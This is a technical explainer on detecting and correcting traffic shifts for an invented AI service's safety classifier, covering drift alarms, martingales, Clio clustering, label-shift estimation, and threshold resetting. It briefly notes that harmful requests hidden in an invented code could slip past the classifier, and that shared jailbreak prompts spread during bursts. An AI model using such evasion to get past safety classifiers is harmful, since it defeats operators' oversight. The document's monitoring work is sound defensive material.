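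Leong also simulated smaller, lasting shifts. The KS detector caught at least 80% of them only when shifted prompts made up 20% of traffic. CUSUM and a moving average that gives recent scores more weight needed only 4%, but both took more than 900 requests to detect a shift that small. Even 4% is more than four times the extra harmful share in burst A. However, each simulated stream had only 5,000 requests, which the invented service receives in 43 seconds, so the service could use much longer windows to find smaller shifts.

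False alarms may be a bigger obstacle than delay. When Leong mixed benign prompts from five kinds of source, including creative writing and computer code, the KS detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong tested mixed traffic with only one classifier, and false alarms hardly increased in one CUSUM run but occurred in practically every stream in another.

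An operator should therefore use its own traffic to set the alarm limit. For long deployments, Leong recommends a reference sample that moves forward in time, so that gradual, harmless changes don't set off the alarm. But a burst that grows slowly could then become part of the reference, so keeping a fixed sample as well would be sensible.

### Betting that traffic has changed

Repeating a test makes false alarms accumulate. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every hour, would raise at least one false alarm on 71% of days when traffic has not changed. Test martingales avoid this problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains them with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets, request by request, that traffic has changed. If it has not, the odds are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1 however long the betting continues. If the gambler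 becomes rich, traffic has probably changed.

Suppose the alarm sounds when the gambler reaches $1,000. If many gamblers played against unchanged traffic, each stopping at $1,000, their average wealth couldn't exceed $1, because the odds are fair. None of them can have less than $0, so if more than one in 1,000 reached $1,000, the average would be above $1. The probability of ever sounding a false alarm is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, however long the detector runs, a result known as Ville's inequality.

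For the invented service, a bet on burst A could multiply the gambler's money by 2.37 after each flagged request and by 0.992 after each unflagged one. On the quiet day, the average multiplier is exactly 1. During burst A, the money typically grows by 0.4% per request and passes $1 million after about 3,500 requests, or 30 seconds. If the alarm is set at $1 million, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most one in a million.

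But a gambler who starts on a quiet day will have lost almost everything by the time a burst begins. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure solves this by starting a new gambler with $1 at every request and adding up their wealth. CUSUM solves it by resetting its sum to zero whenever it would become negative.

The new procedure has a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance that one ever occurs. The first false alarm comes after an average of at least *c* requests, where *c* is set in advance. Prinster and colleagues set *c* to 20,000 in one experiment, but the invented service would receive that many requests in three minutes. With *c* set to one billion, the average time to the first false alarm would be at least 100 days, and the procedure would still detect burst A in about 45 seconds.

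The same approach works with scores. Prinster and colleagues have the gambler bet on how each new case ranks among stored ones. If traffic has not changed, every rank is equally likely.

The guarantee holds only if the gambler's odds are fair, and an operator never knows the quiet-day rate exactly. In simulations, Leong found false-alarm rates of at most 0.8% when the detector had the exact average score of quiet traffic, but 1.0% to 4.5% when it had an estimate from 500 scores. A daily cycle would also make the odds unfair. Martingales are not necessarily faster, either. When Leong gave both methods the same reference scores, the KS detector needed an average of 27.5 requests to detect abrupt shifts, while the betting test needed 35.7.

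### Separating mild shifts from harmful ones

A standard test martingale responds to any change, even one that makes the classifier's task easier. WATCH, a system proposed by Prinster and colleagues, is meant to raise an alarm only when a change causes harm. Their example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model will probably do well if more young adults arrive, because it was trained on many such patients and their risk is low, but it needs retraining if much older patients arrive or a new strain of microbe starts to affect children severely.

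WATCH runs two martingales. The first monitors only the inputs, such as the patients' ages, and the second monitors how well the model's predictions fit the true outcomes. When the first detects a change, WATCH starts reweighting its stored cases so that their mix resembles that of the new cases. If the model's errors still look unusual after the reweighting, the second martingale sounds an alarm. Otherwise, the shift was mild.

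The two martingales also help identify the cause of an alarm. If both have detected a change, WATCH attributes the alarm to inputs that differ too much from the stored cases for reweighting to work. If only the second has detected a change, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, which is called concept shift.

In experiments on medical spending, superconductors and bicycle rentals, Prinster and colleagues introduced mild shifts after the 500th test case. Standard martingales raised unnecessary alarms on all three datasets, while WATCH adapted without raising any. On corrupted images, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as the standard method. It missed slightly more harmful changes when the corruption was light but fewer when it was severe.

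When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH needed an average of 121 to 183 cases to detect it. A method with a similar guarantee that tracked prediction errors directly needed 480 to 985. (A corrected version of the paper adds an assumption that the original proof had left out, but the experimental findings stand.)

A safety classifier would benefit less, because WATCH needs the true outcome for every case. A random sample of 180 requests to the invented service would usually contain no harmful ones. Reviewers' decisions could supply labels for flagged requests, but not for the requests that the classifier missed.

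WATCH also has no separate diagnosis for label shift. Burst A changes both the mix of requests and the probability that a given text is harmful, so both martingales could detect it. WATCH would then attribute the change to unfamiliar inputs, even though familiar harmful requests had become more common.

### Finding the cause of an alarm

An operator's own changes can look like a burst. Xie lists possible sources of drift besides users' prompts, including the model, its tools and the refusal policy. If an update to the invented service's language model raised the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.5% to 1%, the number of flags would rise to 108,900. This is almost the same number as in burst B, when an accident in the news brings a million harmless questions about chemicals.

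| Illustration | Burst A: more harmful users | Burst B: curious users | Model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total requests | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Flags | 139,500 | 108,950 | 108,900 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Stored benign prompts flagged on rescoring | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The operator should rule out its own changes first, because that needs no new labels. It can check whether the alarm followed a release and run a stored set of benign prompts through the current system. If the system now flags more of them than before, users are not the cause. Releasing an update to a small share of traffic at first also helps, because a burst would raise the flag rate under both versions, while a faulty update would raise it only under the new one.

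It is less clear how much damage an update can do. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. When they disturbed the embeddings to imitate a model update, the classifiers' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing. But average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who monitored confidence alone could easily underestimate the failure.

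Sahoo and colleagues describe the disturbance as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula for random noise implies about 30 degrees. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. Shire and Kim, who replaced actual language models, found that AUC hardly changed while false-positive rates often doubled. Real updates may therefore be more likely to cause a false burst than to make the classifier useless. Sahoo and colleagues sensibly recommend testing the classifier on labeled data at every model update, which would reveal both problems.

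If the stored prompts score as before, reviewers can distinguish a surge of harmful users from a surge of curious ones by reading a random sample of recent flags. Among 100 flags, they would find about 65 harmful requests in burst A and 8 in burst B, compared with 15 on the quiet day. Burst A is clearly different from the quiet day, but burst B differs by only about two standard errors, so reviewers should read 300 flags to be more certain. They can do this within hours if the policy depends on the text alone. If it depends on intent, they may also need the account's history.

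### Grouping requests by topic

A burst won't show up in the scores if the classifier gives the new requests low scores. For example, a viral trick that hides harmful requests in an invented code might leave both the flag rate and the KS statistic unchanged. One option is to monitor embeddings instead. Leong tested a detector of this kind. It raised an alarm on all 120 shifted streams as soon as it had 100 shifted prompts, but it also raised alarms on up to 10% of unshifted windows. Such an alarm still doesn't show what people are asking about.

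Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) can help detect a burst in live traffic. A language model summarizes each conversation, and software converts the summaries to embeddings and groups similar ones. A model then titles each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

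After an alarm, the operator could compare the size of each topic with its size in earlier weeks. A sample of 100,000 requests from burst B would contain about 9,000 of the extra questions about chemicals, enough to form a noticeable group. A sample of the same size would contain only about one request from the severe category that had risen to 100 a day. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behavior. The operator could instead group all 59,000 flagged requests, which would include about 90 from the severe category. This would cost around $29 at the same rate.

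Anthropic has used Clio to find abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each conversation was acceptable by itself, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. Text matching would have missed several of these attempts. The same method could reveal a shared jailbreak prompt during a burst, even if each user changed the wording a little.

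Clio also helps when staff don't know what to look for. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic grouped conversations that used the feature and adjusted its safeguards. Before that year's US election, staff reviewed groups of conversations about politics. When a group looked suspicious, Anthropic analyzed it further, had authorized staff read a limited amount of it, and sometimes removed accounts. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts for appearing in a suspicious group, because the group can include innocent users.

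For these investigations, Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections, including the minimum group size, so that staff can trace a group to its accounts. This makes small groups visible but exposes more about individual users. Only a few authorized employees can see the results.

Topic groups can also show where a classifier makes mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate conversations for concerning behavior on a scale from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating in each group with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The exceptions included these:

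| Problem | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Over-triggering: many flags, little concern | Advice on résumés, programming questions related to security, combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons |
| Under-triggering: few flags, much concern | Translations of sexually explicit text, role-play with sensitive themes (31% flagged) |

This information helps an operator prepare for a burst. If an operator knows that its classifier flags harmless questions about network security, it can expect false alarms after a major hacking incident. However, Tamkin and colleagues treated the language model's ratings as correct, so the comparison would not reveal a kind of harm that both the model and the classifiers overlooked.

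### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

Alarms based on flags, scores or topics show that traffic has changed, but the classifier may still be making as few mistakes as before. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) propose a test for lost accuracy that doesn't need labels for the new data. They train a second, simple model to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's decisions is correct, using 12 features of the classifier's output, such as its confidence and the gap between its two most likely answers. The filter compares the average probability on new data with the average on a labeled test set.

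The filter assumes by default that accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable margin, and it classifies the classifier as suitable only if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, which may mean that accuracy has fallen or that the sample was too small. This approach suits a safety system because a lack of data doesn't count as evidence that the classifier is still accurate enough.

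On a dataset of toxic comments, the filter's decisions were right 93.3% of the time, and it wrongly approved the classifier in 0.2% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. Those comments came from the same source as the training data, so they were an easier test than a news event would be. In about 8,400 experiments on satellite images, which included data from later years and other regions, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points.

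The method has two serious limits for bursts. Pouget and colleagues designed it for covariate shift, not the label shift in burst A. It also depends on the second model staying calibrated on the new data, which nobody can confirm without labels. In the experiment by Sahoo and colleagues, the toxicity classifier had an average confidence of 0.73, but only 51.7% of its decisions were correct. A filter that relied on such confidence might detect a problem but would probably underestimate its size.

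Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the invented service. It falls only from 99.5% on the quiet day to 99.4% during burst A, although the classifier misses ten times as many harmful requests. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the quiet day. To monitor both kinds of error, the operator would need to track recall and the false-positive rate separately, using labeled requests.

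Even those rates stay the same during burst A, so an alarm for lost accuracy would not go off even as the scores became badly miscalibrated. Only an alarm for changed traffic would warn the operator that the stored calibration curve might no longer apply. Xie suggests that after such an alarm, an operator may have to suspend its old calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions.

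## Estimating the share of harmful requests during a burst

To correct the classifier's scores during a burst, the operator needs to know the new prevalence of harmful requests, which an alarm for changed traffic doesn't measure. The fastest way to estimate it is from the flags and scores that the classifier already produces. Each such estimate assumes that something about the classifier or the traffic has stayed the same since the quiet day. Reviewers' labels take longer to collect, but the operator can use them to check that assumption.

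### The adjusted count

Some flags come from harmful requests and the rest from benign ones:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

If the operator knows recall and the false-positive rate from a quiet day, prevalence is the only unknown. Solving for it gives the adjusted count:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In burst A, where harmful requests become ten times as common, the invented classifier flags 1.395% of requests. Subtracting the false-positive rate of 0.5% leaves 0.895%. Dividing that by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (0.90 − 0.005 = 0.895) gives 1%, the true prevalence. An operator who treated every flagged request as harmful would have estimated 1.4%. On the quiet day, the same mistake would give an estimate of 0.59%, when the true prevalence is 0.1%.

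The adjusted count also gives an estimate quickly. One minute of data from burst A would put prevalence between about 0.7% and 1.3%, and an hour would narrow the margin to 0.04 percentage points. After that, uncertainty in the stored recall is the larger source of error. The quiet-day record put recall between 83% and 95%, which means a prevalence between 0.95% and 1.08%. That is accurate enough for most decisions during a tenfold rise.

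### When the false-positive rate changes

The false-positive rate matters much more than recall when harmful requests are rare. Suppose harmful traffic stays at its quiet-day level but the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% to 0.6%, perhaps because students have started a course on network security. The classifier now flags 68,940 requests instead of 58,950. An operator who still assumed 0.5% would estimate a prevalence of 0.21%, about double the true figure. If the rate fell to 0.4% instead, the estimate would be an impossible −0.01%.

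On this service, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate changes the estimate by about 0.11 points. That hardly matters when prevalence is 1%, but it is more than the prevalence on a quiet day. The adjusted count can't measure a surge in a rare category. Even an error of 0.01 points changes the estimate by about 1,100 harmful requests a day, so a rise from 10 to 100 requests about nerve agents would be undetectable.

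Burst B, the million harmless questions about chemicals, raises the false-positive rate to 0.91%. The classifier flags 0.99% of requests, and the adjusted count gives a prevalence of 0.55% when the true prevalence is 0.09%. The operator would believe that 60,000 harmful requests had arrived that day instead of 10,000.

The operator can sometimes catch this error without labels by repeating the calculation at another threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 60% of harmful requests, 0.05% of ordinary benign ones and 0.1% of the extra questions. The adjusted count is then 0.10%, compared with 0.55% at the usual threshold. In burst A, both thresholds would give 1%, because under label shift every threshold gives the same prevalence apart from random error. A gap larger than random error therefore rules out pure label shift, but agreement is weaker evidence, since benign questions that closely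 resembled harmful requests could raise both estimates by the same amount.

### Several kinds of harm at once

Black-box shift estimation extends the adjusted count to more than two classes. Lipton and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and Alexandari and colleagues describe how it works. The operator first uses labeled data to build a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each verdict to each true class. Suppose the invented classifier has two kinds of flag:

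| Illustration: verdict | Fraud requests | Weapons requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 84% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Weapons | 5% | 84% | 0.2% |
| Benign | 11% | 6% | 99.5% |

On a quiet day, the service receives 8,000 requests for help with fraud and 2,000 about weapons. Then weapons requests rise to 50,000, while the number of fraud requests and the total number of requests stay the same. Fraud flags rise from 36,890 to 41,546 because the classifier mistakes some weapons requests for fraud. If the operator applied the adjusted count to fraud flags alone, it would estimate about 13,600 fraud requests, when there are still only 8,000.

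Using the confusion matrix avoids this mistake. Each row gives one equation, in which the share of requests with that verdict equals the sum of the contributions from the three classes. Solving the equations gives 8,000 fraud requests and 50,000 weapons requests. The calculation needs only verdicts, not calibrated scores. But when the classifier often confuses two classes, small errors in the matrix can cause large errors in the answer. Some shares can even come out negative, and the method replaces these with zero.

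### Using every score

A flag count gives a request just above the threshold the same weight as one scored 0.99. Expectation-maximization (EM), which Saerens and colleagues applied to this problem in 2002, uses the scores themselves. Starting from the old prevalence, it corrects every score with the prior-odds rule, then averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of prevalence. It repeats both steps with each new estimate until the estimate no longer changes.

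To illustrate the steps with burst A, we can simplify the scores, giving every flagged request the quiet-day precision of 15.3% and every other request 0.01%. The average score over the burst's traffic is 0.22%, already higher than 0.1%. Correcting the scores for a prevalence of 0.22% raises their average to 0.42%. The next rounds give 0.65%, 0.82% and 0.91%, and after nine rounds the estimate is 1.00%. With only two possible scores, EM gives the same answer as the adjusted count, so it would also fail on burst B. With a full range of scores, EM can use the difference between borderline and obvious cases.

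Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood EM maximizes is concave, so EM can't settle on a local maximum that is worse than the global one. Its weakness is that it assumes the scores are calibrated. They found that temperature scaling often left the average score for a class too high or too low, and that adding a constant for each class corrected this. With this bias-corrected calibration, EM outperformed black-box shift estimation and a refined version of it on image datasets, including scans of diabetic eye disease. With two classes, this calibration is the same as Platt scaling.

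Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They measured the error in the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one. These are the results for the most extreme shifts, with 2,500 labeled images for calibration:

| Calibration | Refined confusion-matrix method | EM |
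|---|---|---|
| None | 5.27 | 14.06 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.03 | 9.53 |
| Temperature scaling with a constant per class | 4.66 | 3.16 |
| Separate scale and constant per class | 4.07 | 0.89 |

The figures are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000. EM was less accurate than the confusion matrix before calibration and more accurate after it, although the two methods were about equal in the third row with 4,000 labeled images. An operator that hasn't checked its classifier's calibration is safer using the confusion matrix.

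EM also needs a figure for the old prevalence. Alexandari and colleagues use the average calibrated score on the calibration data instead of the share of harmful labels. They prove that, with enough data, this is the only choice for which EM estimates no change in prevalence when traffic has not changed. In their experiments, poorly calibrated classifiers performed worse when EM used the labels, but Zhang and colleagues found that using the labels improved results when calibration was poor. If the average score matches the share of harmful labels, as it should after Platt scaling, the choice makes no difference.

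Zhang and colleagues also propose their own method, which was more accurate than EM in every row of the table. It first counts the classifier's most confident verdicts. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each score using the shares counted so far, and adds the most likely class to the count. This works for ten classes of similar size but could fail for a rare class. On the invented service, the method would first count the most confident 90% of verdicts, which might all be "benign". The estimated prevalence would then be zero, and every later correction would multiply the odds of harm by zero.

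### Estimates that update with each request

Batch methods such as EM process a stored set of scores several times. Online methods revise the estimate as each case arrives, which saves memory and computing time. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) presents a batch method and an online version, both tested on images.

The scores here are Kullback–Leibler divergences between the estimated and true shares of the classes, so a perfect estimate scores zero. On ImageNet with very uneven classes, the batch version scored 0.180 and the online version 0.224 in the most unbalanced test, while black-box shift estimation scored 0.351 and EM 1.584. On CIFAR-100 with only moderately unbalanced training data, the scores were much closer. EM scored 0.109, and black-box shift estimation scored 0.069, which beat the online method's 0.082. The ranking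 of methods depends heavily on the data, so an operator should test them on its own past traffic.

On CIFAR-100, the online version needed about 1,500 to 2,000 images to settle. On ImageNet, which has many more classes, it needed 10,000 to 11,000. Larger steps would make it settle sooner but leave more error in the estimate. In these tests, the new mix of classes stayed fixed and the method started from equal shares, so the delays measure how long it takes to find a stable mix, not how well it would follow a burst that begins partway through.

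In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) simulated a jump in the share of positive cases from 3% to 12%, followed by a gradual decline. The estimated share lagged the jump by 30 to 50 cases. In a separate test on mammography data, where positive cases were four times as rare as in training, the online method reached an F1 score of 0.68, compared with 0.61 for black-box shift estimation.

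The settings in those experiments would not suit the invented service. The estimate combines the latest case's probability with the share of the last 100 cases that look more like positives than negatives. On a quiet day, an average of 0.1 in every 100 requests is harmful, but a single request scored 0.90 would raise the estimate by two percentage points, the maximum for one step and 20 times the true prevalence. Alsulaimawi also warns that relying on confident predictions biases the estimate downward when positives are rare, because the model is confident about negatives far more often. Counting recent cases is meant to offset this bias, but here it could overcorrect, because all flagged requests would count as positives and they alone make up 0.59% of quiet traffic.

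A high-volume service has less need for an online method, because it receives 100,000 requests in under 15 minutes and could run EM on the latest 100,000 scores every minute. The online versions make more sense on small devices, which Hu and Barria had in mind, or when even a few minutes' delay is too long.

### Two assumptions about what stays the same

All the estimators so far assume label shift, meaning that harmful and benign requests each keep their usual distribution of scores. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) calls this the assumption of stable class-conditional densities and contrasts it with the assumption of a stable calibration curve, under which a given score keeps the same probability of harm. An operator who assumes a stable calibration curve estimates the harmful share by using the quiet-day curve to convert each new score to a probability, then averaging the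 probabilities.

The two assumptions can give very different results from the same flags:

| Illustration | Quiet day | Burst A | Burst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.59% | 1.40% | 0.99% |
| Estimate with a stable calibration curve | 0.10% | 0.22% | 0.16% |
| Estimate with stable class-conditional distributions | 0.10% | 1.00% | 0.55% |
| True prevalence | 0.10% | 1.00% | 0.09% |

For the first estimate in burst A, the operator assumes that 15.3% of the 139,500 flagged requests are harmful, as on the quiet day, and 0.01% of the unflagged ones. That makes about 22,300 harmful requests, or 0.22% of all requests. The first round of EM gives the same figure, and EM then corrects the scores. For burst B, both estimates are too high, but the one from the calibration curve is closer because it attributes most of the extra flags to benign requests.

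Wu and Resnick explain that assuming a stable calibration curve dampens the effect of any change in the scores and limits the range of possible estimates. Even if the classifier flagged every request, the estimate from this flag count could not exceed 15.3%. Assuming stable class-conditional distributions instead amplifies the effect of a change and can push the estimate to 0% or 100%.

The choice again depends on whether the user's intent or the text alone determines the label. Wu and Resnick's example for class-conditional distributions is a product review, where the buyer's opinion determines the words. Their example for the calibration curve is whether other shoppers find the review helpful, because those shoppers judge the words. Even when the text alone determines the label, the curve can change if the mix of requests with the same score changes.

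Wu and Resnick simulated the cost of choosing wrongly. They created data in which one of the assumptions was true, then estimated the share of positive cases under both:

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate with stable class-conditional densities | Estimate with a stable curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional densities | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Class-conditional densities | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
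| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The choice mattered much less with a strong classifier, because few of its scores were ambiguous. The invented classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, yet most of its flags are wrong at a prevalence of 0.1%, and the two estimates for burst A differ by a factor of 4.5. When harms are rare, the operator can ignore the choice only if the classifier's false-positive rate is extremely low.

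### Toxic comments on Reddit and Twitter/X

Wu and Resnick also compared the assumptions on real comments about the news. Their classifier was the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. They took about 1,150 comments from August 2021 from each of three platforms and had five people label each comment. They then estimated the share of toxic comments for each week of 2022. Their estimates were 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter/X and 12.93% for YouTube.

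The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error, which was small. For late 2022, assuming stable class-conditional densities implied that Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit, while assuming a stable calibration curve implied that it was more toxic. An auditor who reported only one of these estimates with its confidence interval would have misled readers about how much was known.

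In May 2022, Wu and Resnick detected that the Perspective API had started to give many comments much lower scores. They treated the old and new versions as two classifiers and fitted a calibration curve to each, using the labeled comments from 2021. Estimates based on stable class-conditional densities dropped sharply at the changeover. Estimates based on a stable calibration curve rose slightly on Reddit and YouTube and fell slightly on Twitter/X. Wu and Resnick consider the stable curve the better assumption for this task because people probably didn't become much more polite that week.

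This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because there were no labels from 2022 to compare with the estimates. A method that dampens every change would also understate a real rise or fall in toxicity. The changeover is stronger evidence of the danger of relying on a classifier that someone else can update. If an operator buys its safety scores from another company, an update could make prevalence appear to fall overnight, so the operator should regularly rescore stored requests to detect such updates.

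Wu and Resnick suggest a further check that needs no new labels for the period being estimated. The operator calibrates two independent classifiers on the same labeled sample and applies both assumptions to each. If the classifiers' estimates agree under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible. During a burst, however, both classifiers could misclassify the same harmless questions as harmful, so the check can't replace labels.

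### Labeling a sample of flags

The random sample of flags that reviewers read to find the cause of an alarm can also distinguish a harmful share of 0.22% from one of 1%. About 65% of the flags are harmful in burst A and 8% in burst B. With 500 labels, random error is around four percentage points for A and two or three for B, which is too small to confuse the two. Ten reviewers who each labeled two requests a minute would finish in 25 minutes.

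The operator can also turn the result into an estimate of prevalence:

prevalence = (number of flags × share of flags that are harmful) / (recall × total requests)

For burst A, this gives 139,500 × 0.645 / (0.90 × 10,000,000) = 1%. For burst B, it gives 0.09%. Both estimates are correct because the formula uses reviewers' counts of false flags instead of an assumed false-positive rate.

A simple random sample of all requests is much less efficient, since 10,000 requests from a quiet day include only about 10 harmful ones. The table compares the 95% intervals for prevalence from typical results, taking recall as known to be 90%:

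| Illustration | 10,000 random requests | 500 random flags |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.05% to 0.18% | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| Burst A | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.93% to 1.06% |
| Burst B | 0.04% to 0.17% | 0.06% to 0.12% |

The 500 flags give a narrower interval every time, with one-twentieth of the labels. Uncertainty about recall would widen their intervals somewhat, but a fall in recall could make the estimate badly wrong. If burst A's 100,000 harmful requests used a new wording that the classifier caught only 30% of the time, they would produce 30,000 true flags, and dividing by the old recall of 90% would give an estimate of only about 33,000 harmful requests. The random sample would still give the right answer, because it includes requests that the classifier missed.

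### Sampling by score

Stratified sampling combines the advantages of both. The operator samples and weights requests by score, as it did to measure calibration on the quiet day, but can use more than two score groups. Wu and Resnick mention two ways to allocate the labels. One is to label the same number of requests from every score range. The other, Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. The standard deviation is largest when half the group is harmful, so groups near that split get more labels than they would based on size alone.

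Suppose that 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests missed in burst A score just below the threshold. With 5,000 labels, Neyman allocation would divide them like this:

| Illustration: score group | Requests | Harmful | Labels | Harmful requests expected among the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 139,500 | 90,000 | 1,430 | 922 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 8,000 | 580 | 46 |
| All lower scores | 9,760,500 | 2,000 | 2,990 | 0.6 |

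The 95% margin of error for prevalence would be about 0.065 percentage points, compared with 0.28 for a simple random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need about 90,000 labels to reach the same margin. Rough guesses at the harmful shares, based on the quiet-day curve and the adjusted count, are enough for the operator to divide the labels sensibly. Poor guesses widen the interval but don't bias the estimate.

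The margin is less reliable for the lowest scores, where reviewers would usually find no harmful requests. Even if they found none among 2,990, the true share could be about 0.1%, which would add almost 9,800 harmful requests a day. These labels still help the operator detect a large burst that the classifier misses. If a viral prompt in code brought 50,000 harmful requests that all scored close to zero, the sample would contain about 15 of them, while the flag count would hardly change.

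To check which assumption holds, Wu and Resnick recommend labeling a second sample from the new period and comparing it with the first. In burst A, the false-positive rate would still be 0.5%, but the harmful share of flags would have risen from 15% to 65%, so the class-conditional assumption fits. In burst B, both would have changed, so neither assumption would fit.

The operator could then use the new false-positive rate of 0.91% in the adjusted count, which would give the correct 0.09% for burst B. This would provide minute-by-minute estimates between rounds of labeling. The new rate would become outdated as people stopped asking about the accident, so reviewers would have to keep labeling fresh samples until traffic returned to normal.

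## Correcting probabilities and resetting thresholds

Once the operator has estimated the new prevalence, the prior-odds rule converts each old score into a current probability of harm. This conversion alone doesn't change which requests the classifier flags, because that depends on the threshold. The right threshold depends on whether the operator wants to minimize the expected loss from errors, stay within its reviewers' capacity or limit false flags.

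### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a request is harmful with probability *p*. If the operator flags it, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false flag. If the operator lets it through, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is cheaper when:

*p* > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should flag requests with a corrected probability above 0.50. This threshold stays the same during a burst, but the old score that corresponds to it changes. In burst A, when harmful requests become ten times as common, a request with an old score of 0.09 has a 50% chance of being harmful, so the threshold on the old score falls from 0.50 to 0.09.

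Only 15.3% of the invented service's flags are correct on a quiet day, so it must treat a miss as much worse than a false flag. If its scores are calibrated, this also means that its threshold is below 0.153. Suppose the threshold is 0.02, which is right if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false flag. In burst A, it should fall to 0.002.

Suppose again that 100,000 requests in burst A score just below the usual threshold and that 8,000 of them are harmful. That share, 8%, is well above the 2% limit, so the operator should flag all 100,000. On the quiet day, under 1% of requests in the same score range are harmful, so flagging them would do more harm than good.

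Burst B, the million harmless questions about chemicals, calls for the opposite response. The adjusted count gives a prevalence of 0.55%, so an operator who trusted it would also lower the threshold. If the lower threshold caught another 10% of the chemical questions, false flags would almost triple:

| Illustration | Harmful requests missed | False flags | Total cost, in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
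| Burst A, usual threshold | 10,000 | 49,500 | 539,500 |
| Burst A, lower threshold | 2,000 | 141,500 | 239,500 |
| Burst B, usual threshold | 1,000 | 99,950 | 148,950 |
| Burst B, lower threshold | 200 | 292,800 | 302,600 |

Lowering the threshold cuts the total cost by more than half in burst A but doubles it in burst B.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show that errors in the estimated change in prevalence add to any errors in the original calibration, and both affect the corrected probabilities. After one minute of burst A, when the estimated prevalence could be from 0.7% to 1.3%, an old score of 0.09 could mean a probability between 0.41 and 0.57. After an hour, the range narrows to between 0.49 and 0.52, and the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the stored recall. Calibration is a bigger problem for a threshold of 0.002, because even 100,000 labeled requests from below the usual threshold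 would include only about ten harmful ones.

The harm from a classification error also depends on what a flag leads to. An operator that uses the same score to trigger a second check and to decide on bans needs two thresholds, and a burst may justify changing only one.

### Limited reviewers and a fixed false-positive rate

Suppose the invented service's reviewers can handle 60,000 flags a day. The quiet day's 58,950 flags just fit, but burst A produces 139,500. If reviewers took flags in random order, they would find about 38,700 harmful requests. They would find more if the operator raised the threshold until only the 60,000 highest-scoring requests were flagged. A strict threshold that catches 60% of harmful requests and 0.05% of benign ones would produce 64,950 flags, so the threshold would have to be slightly higher than that. The reviewers would then find at least 55,000 harmful requests,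 but up to 45,000 harmful requests would never be flagged, compared with 10,000 at the usual threshold.

The operator could reduce this loss by blocking the 64,950 highest-scoring requests without review. About 92% of them are harmful, but this would also block 4,950 harmless requests. The other 74,550 flags would still be more than the reviewers could handle. The capacity limit is less of a problem for a service that uses a second classifier, which is easier to scale up than a team of reviewers.

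An operator may instead promise to flag no more than 0.5% of benign requests. In burst A, the scores of benign requests keep their usual distribution, so the threshold can stay where it is. The operator can keep the promise without estimating prevalence, but the number of missed harmful requests still rises tenfold. In burst B, the false-positive rate rises to 0.91%, and the operator has to raise the threshold to bring it back down.

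| Aim | Threshold in burst A | Threshold in burst B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost of errors | Lower | Slightly higher |
| At most 60,000 flags a day | Higher | Higher |
| False-positive rate of 0.5% | Unchanged | Higher |

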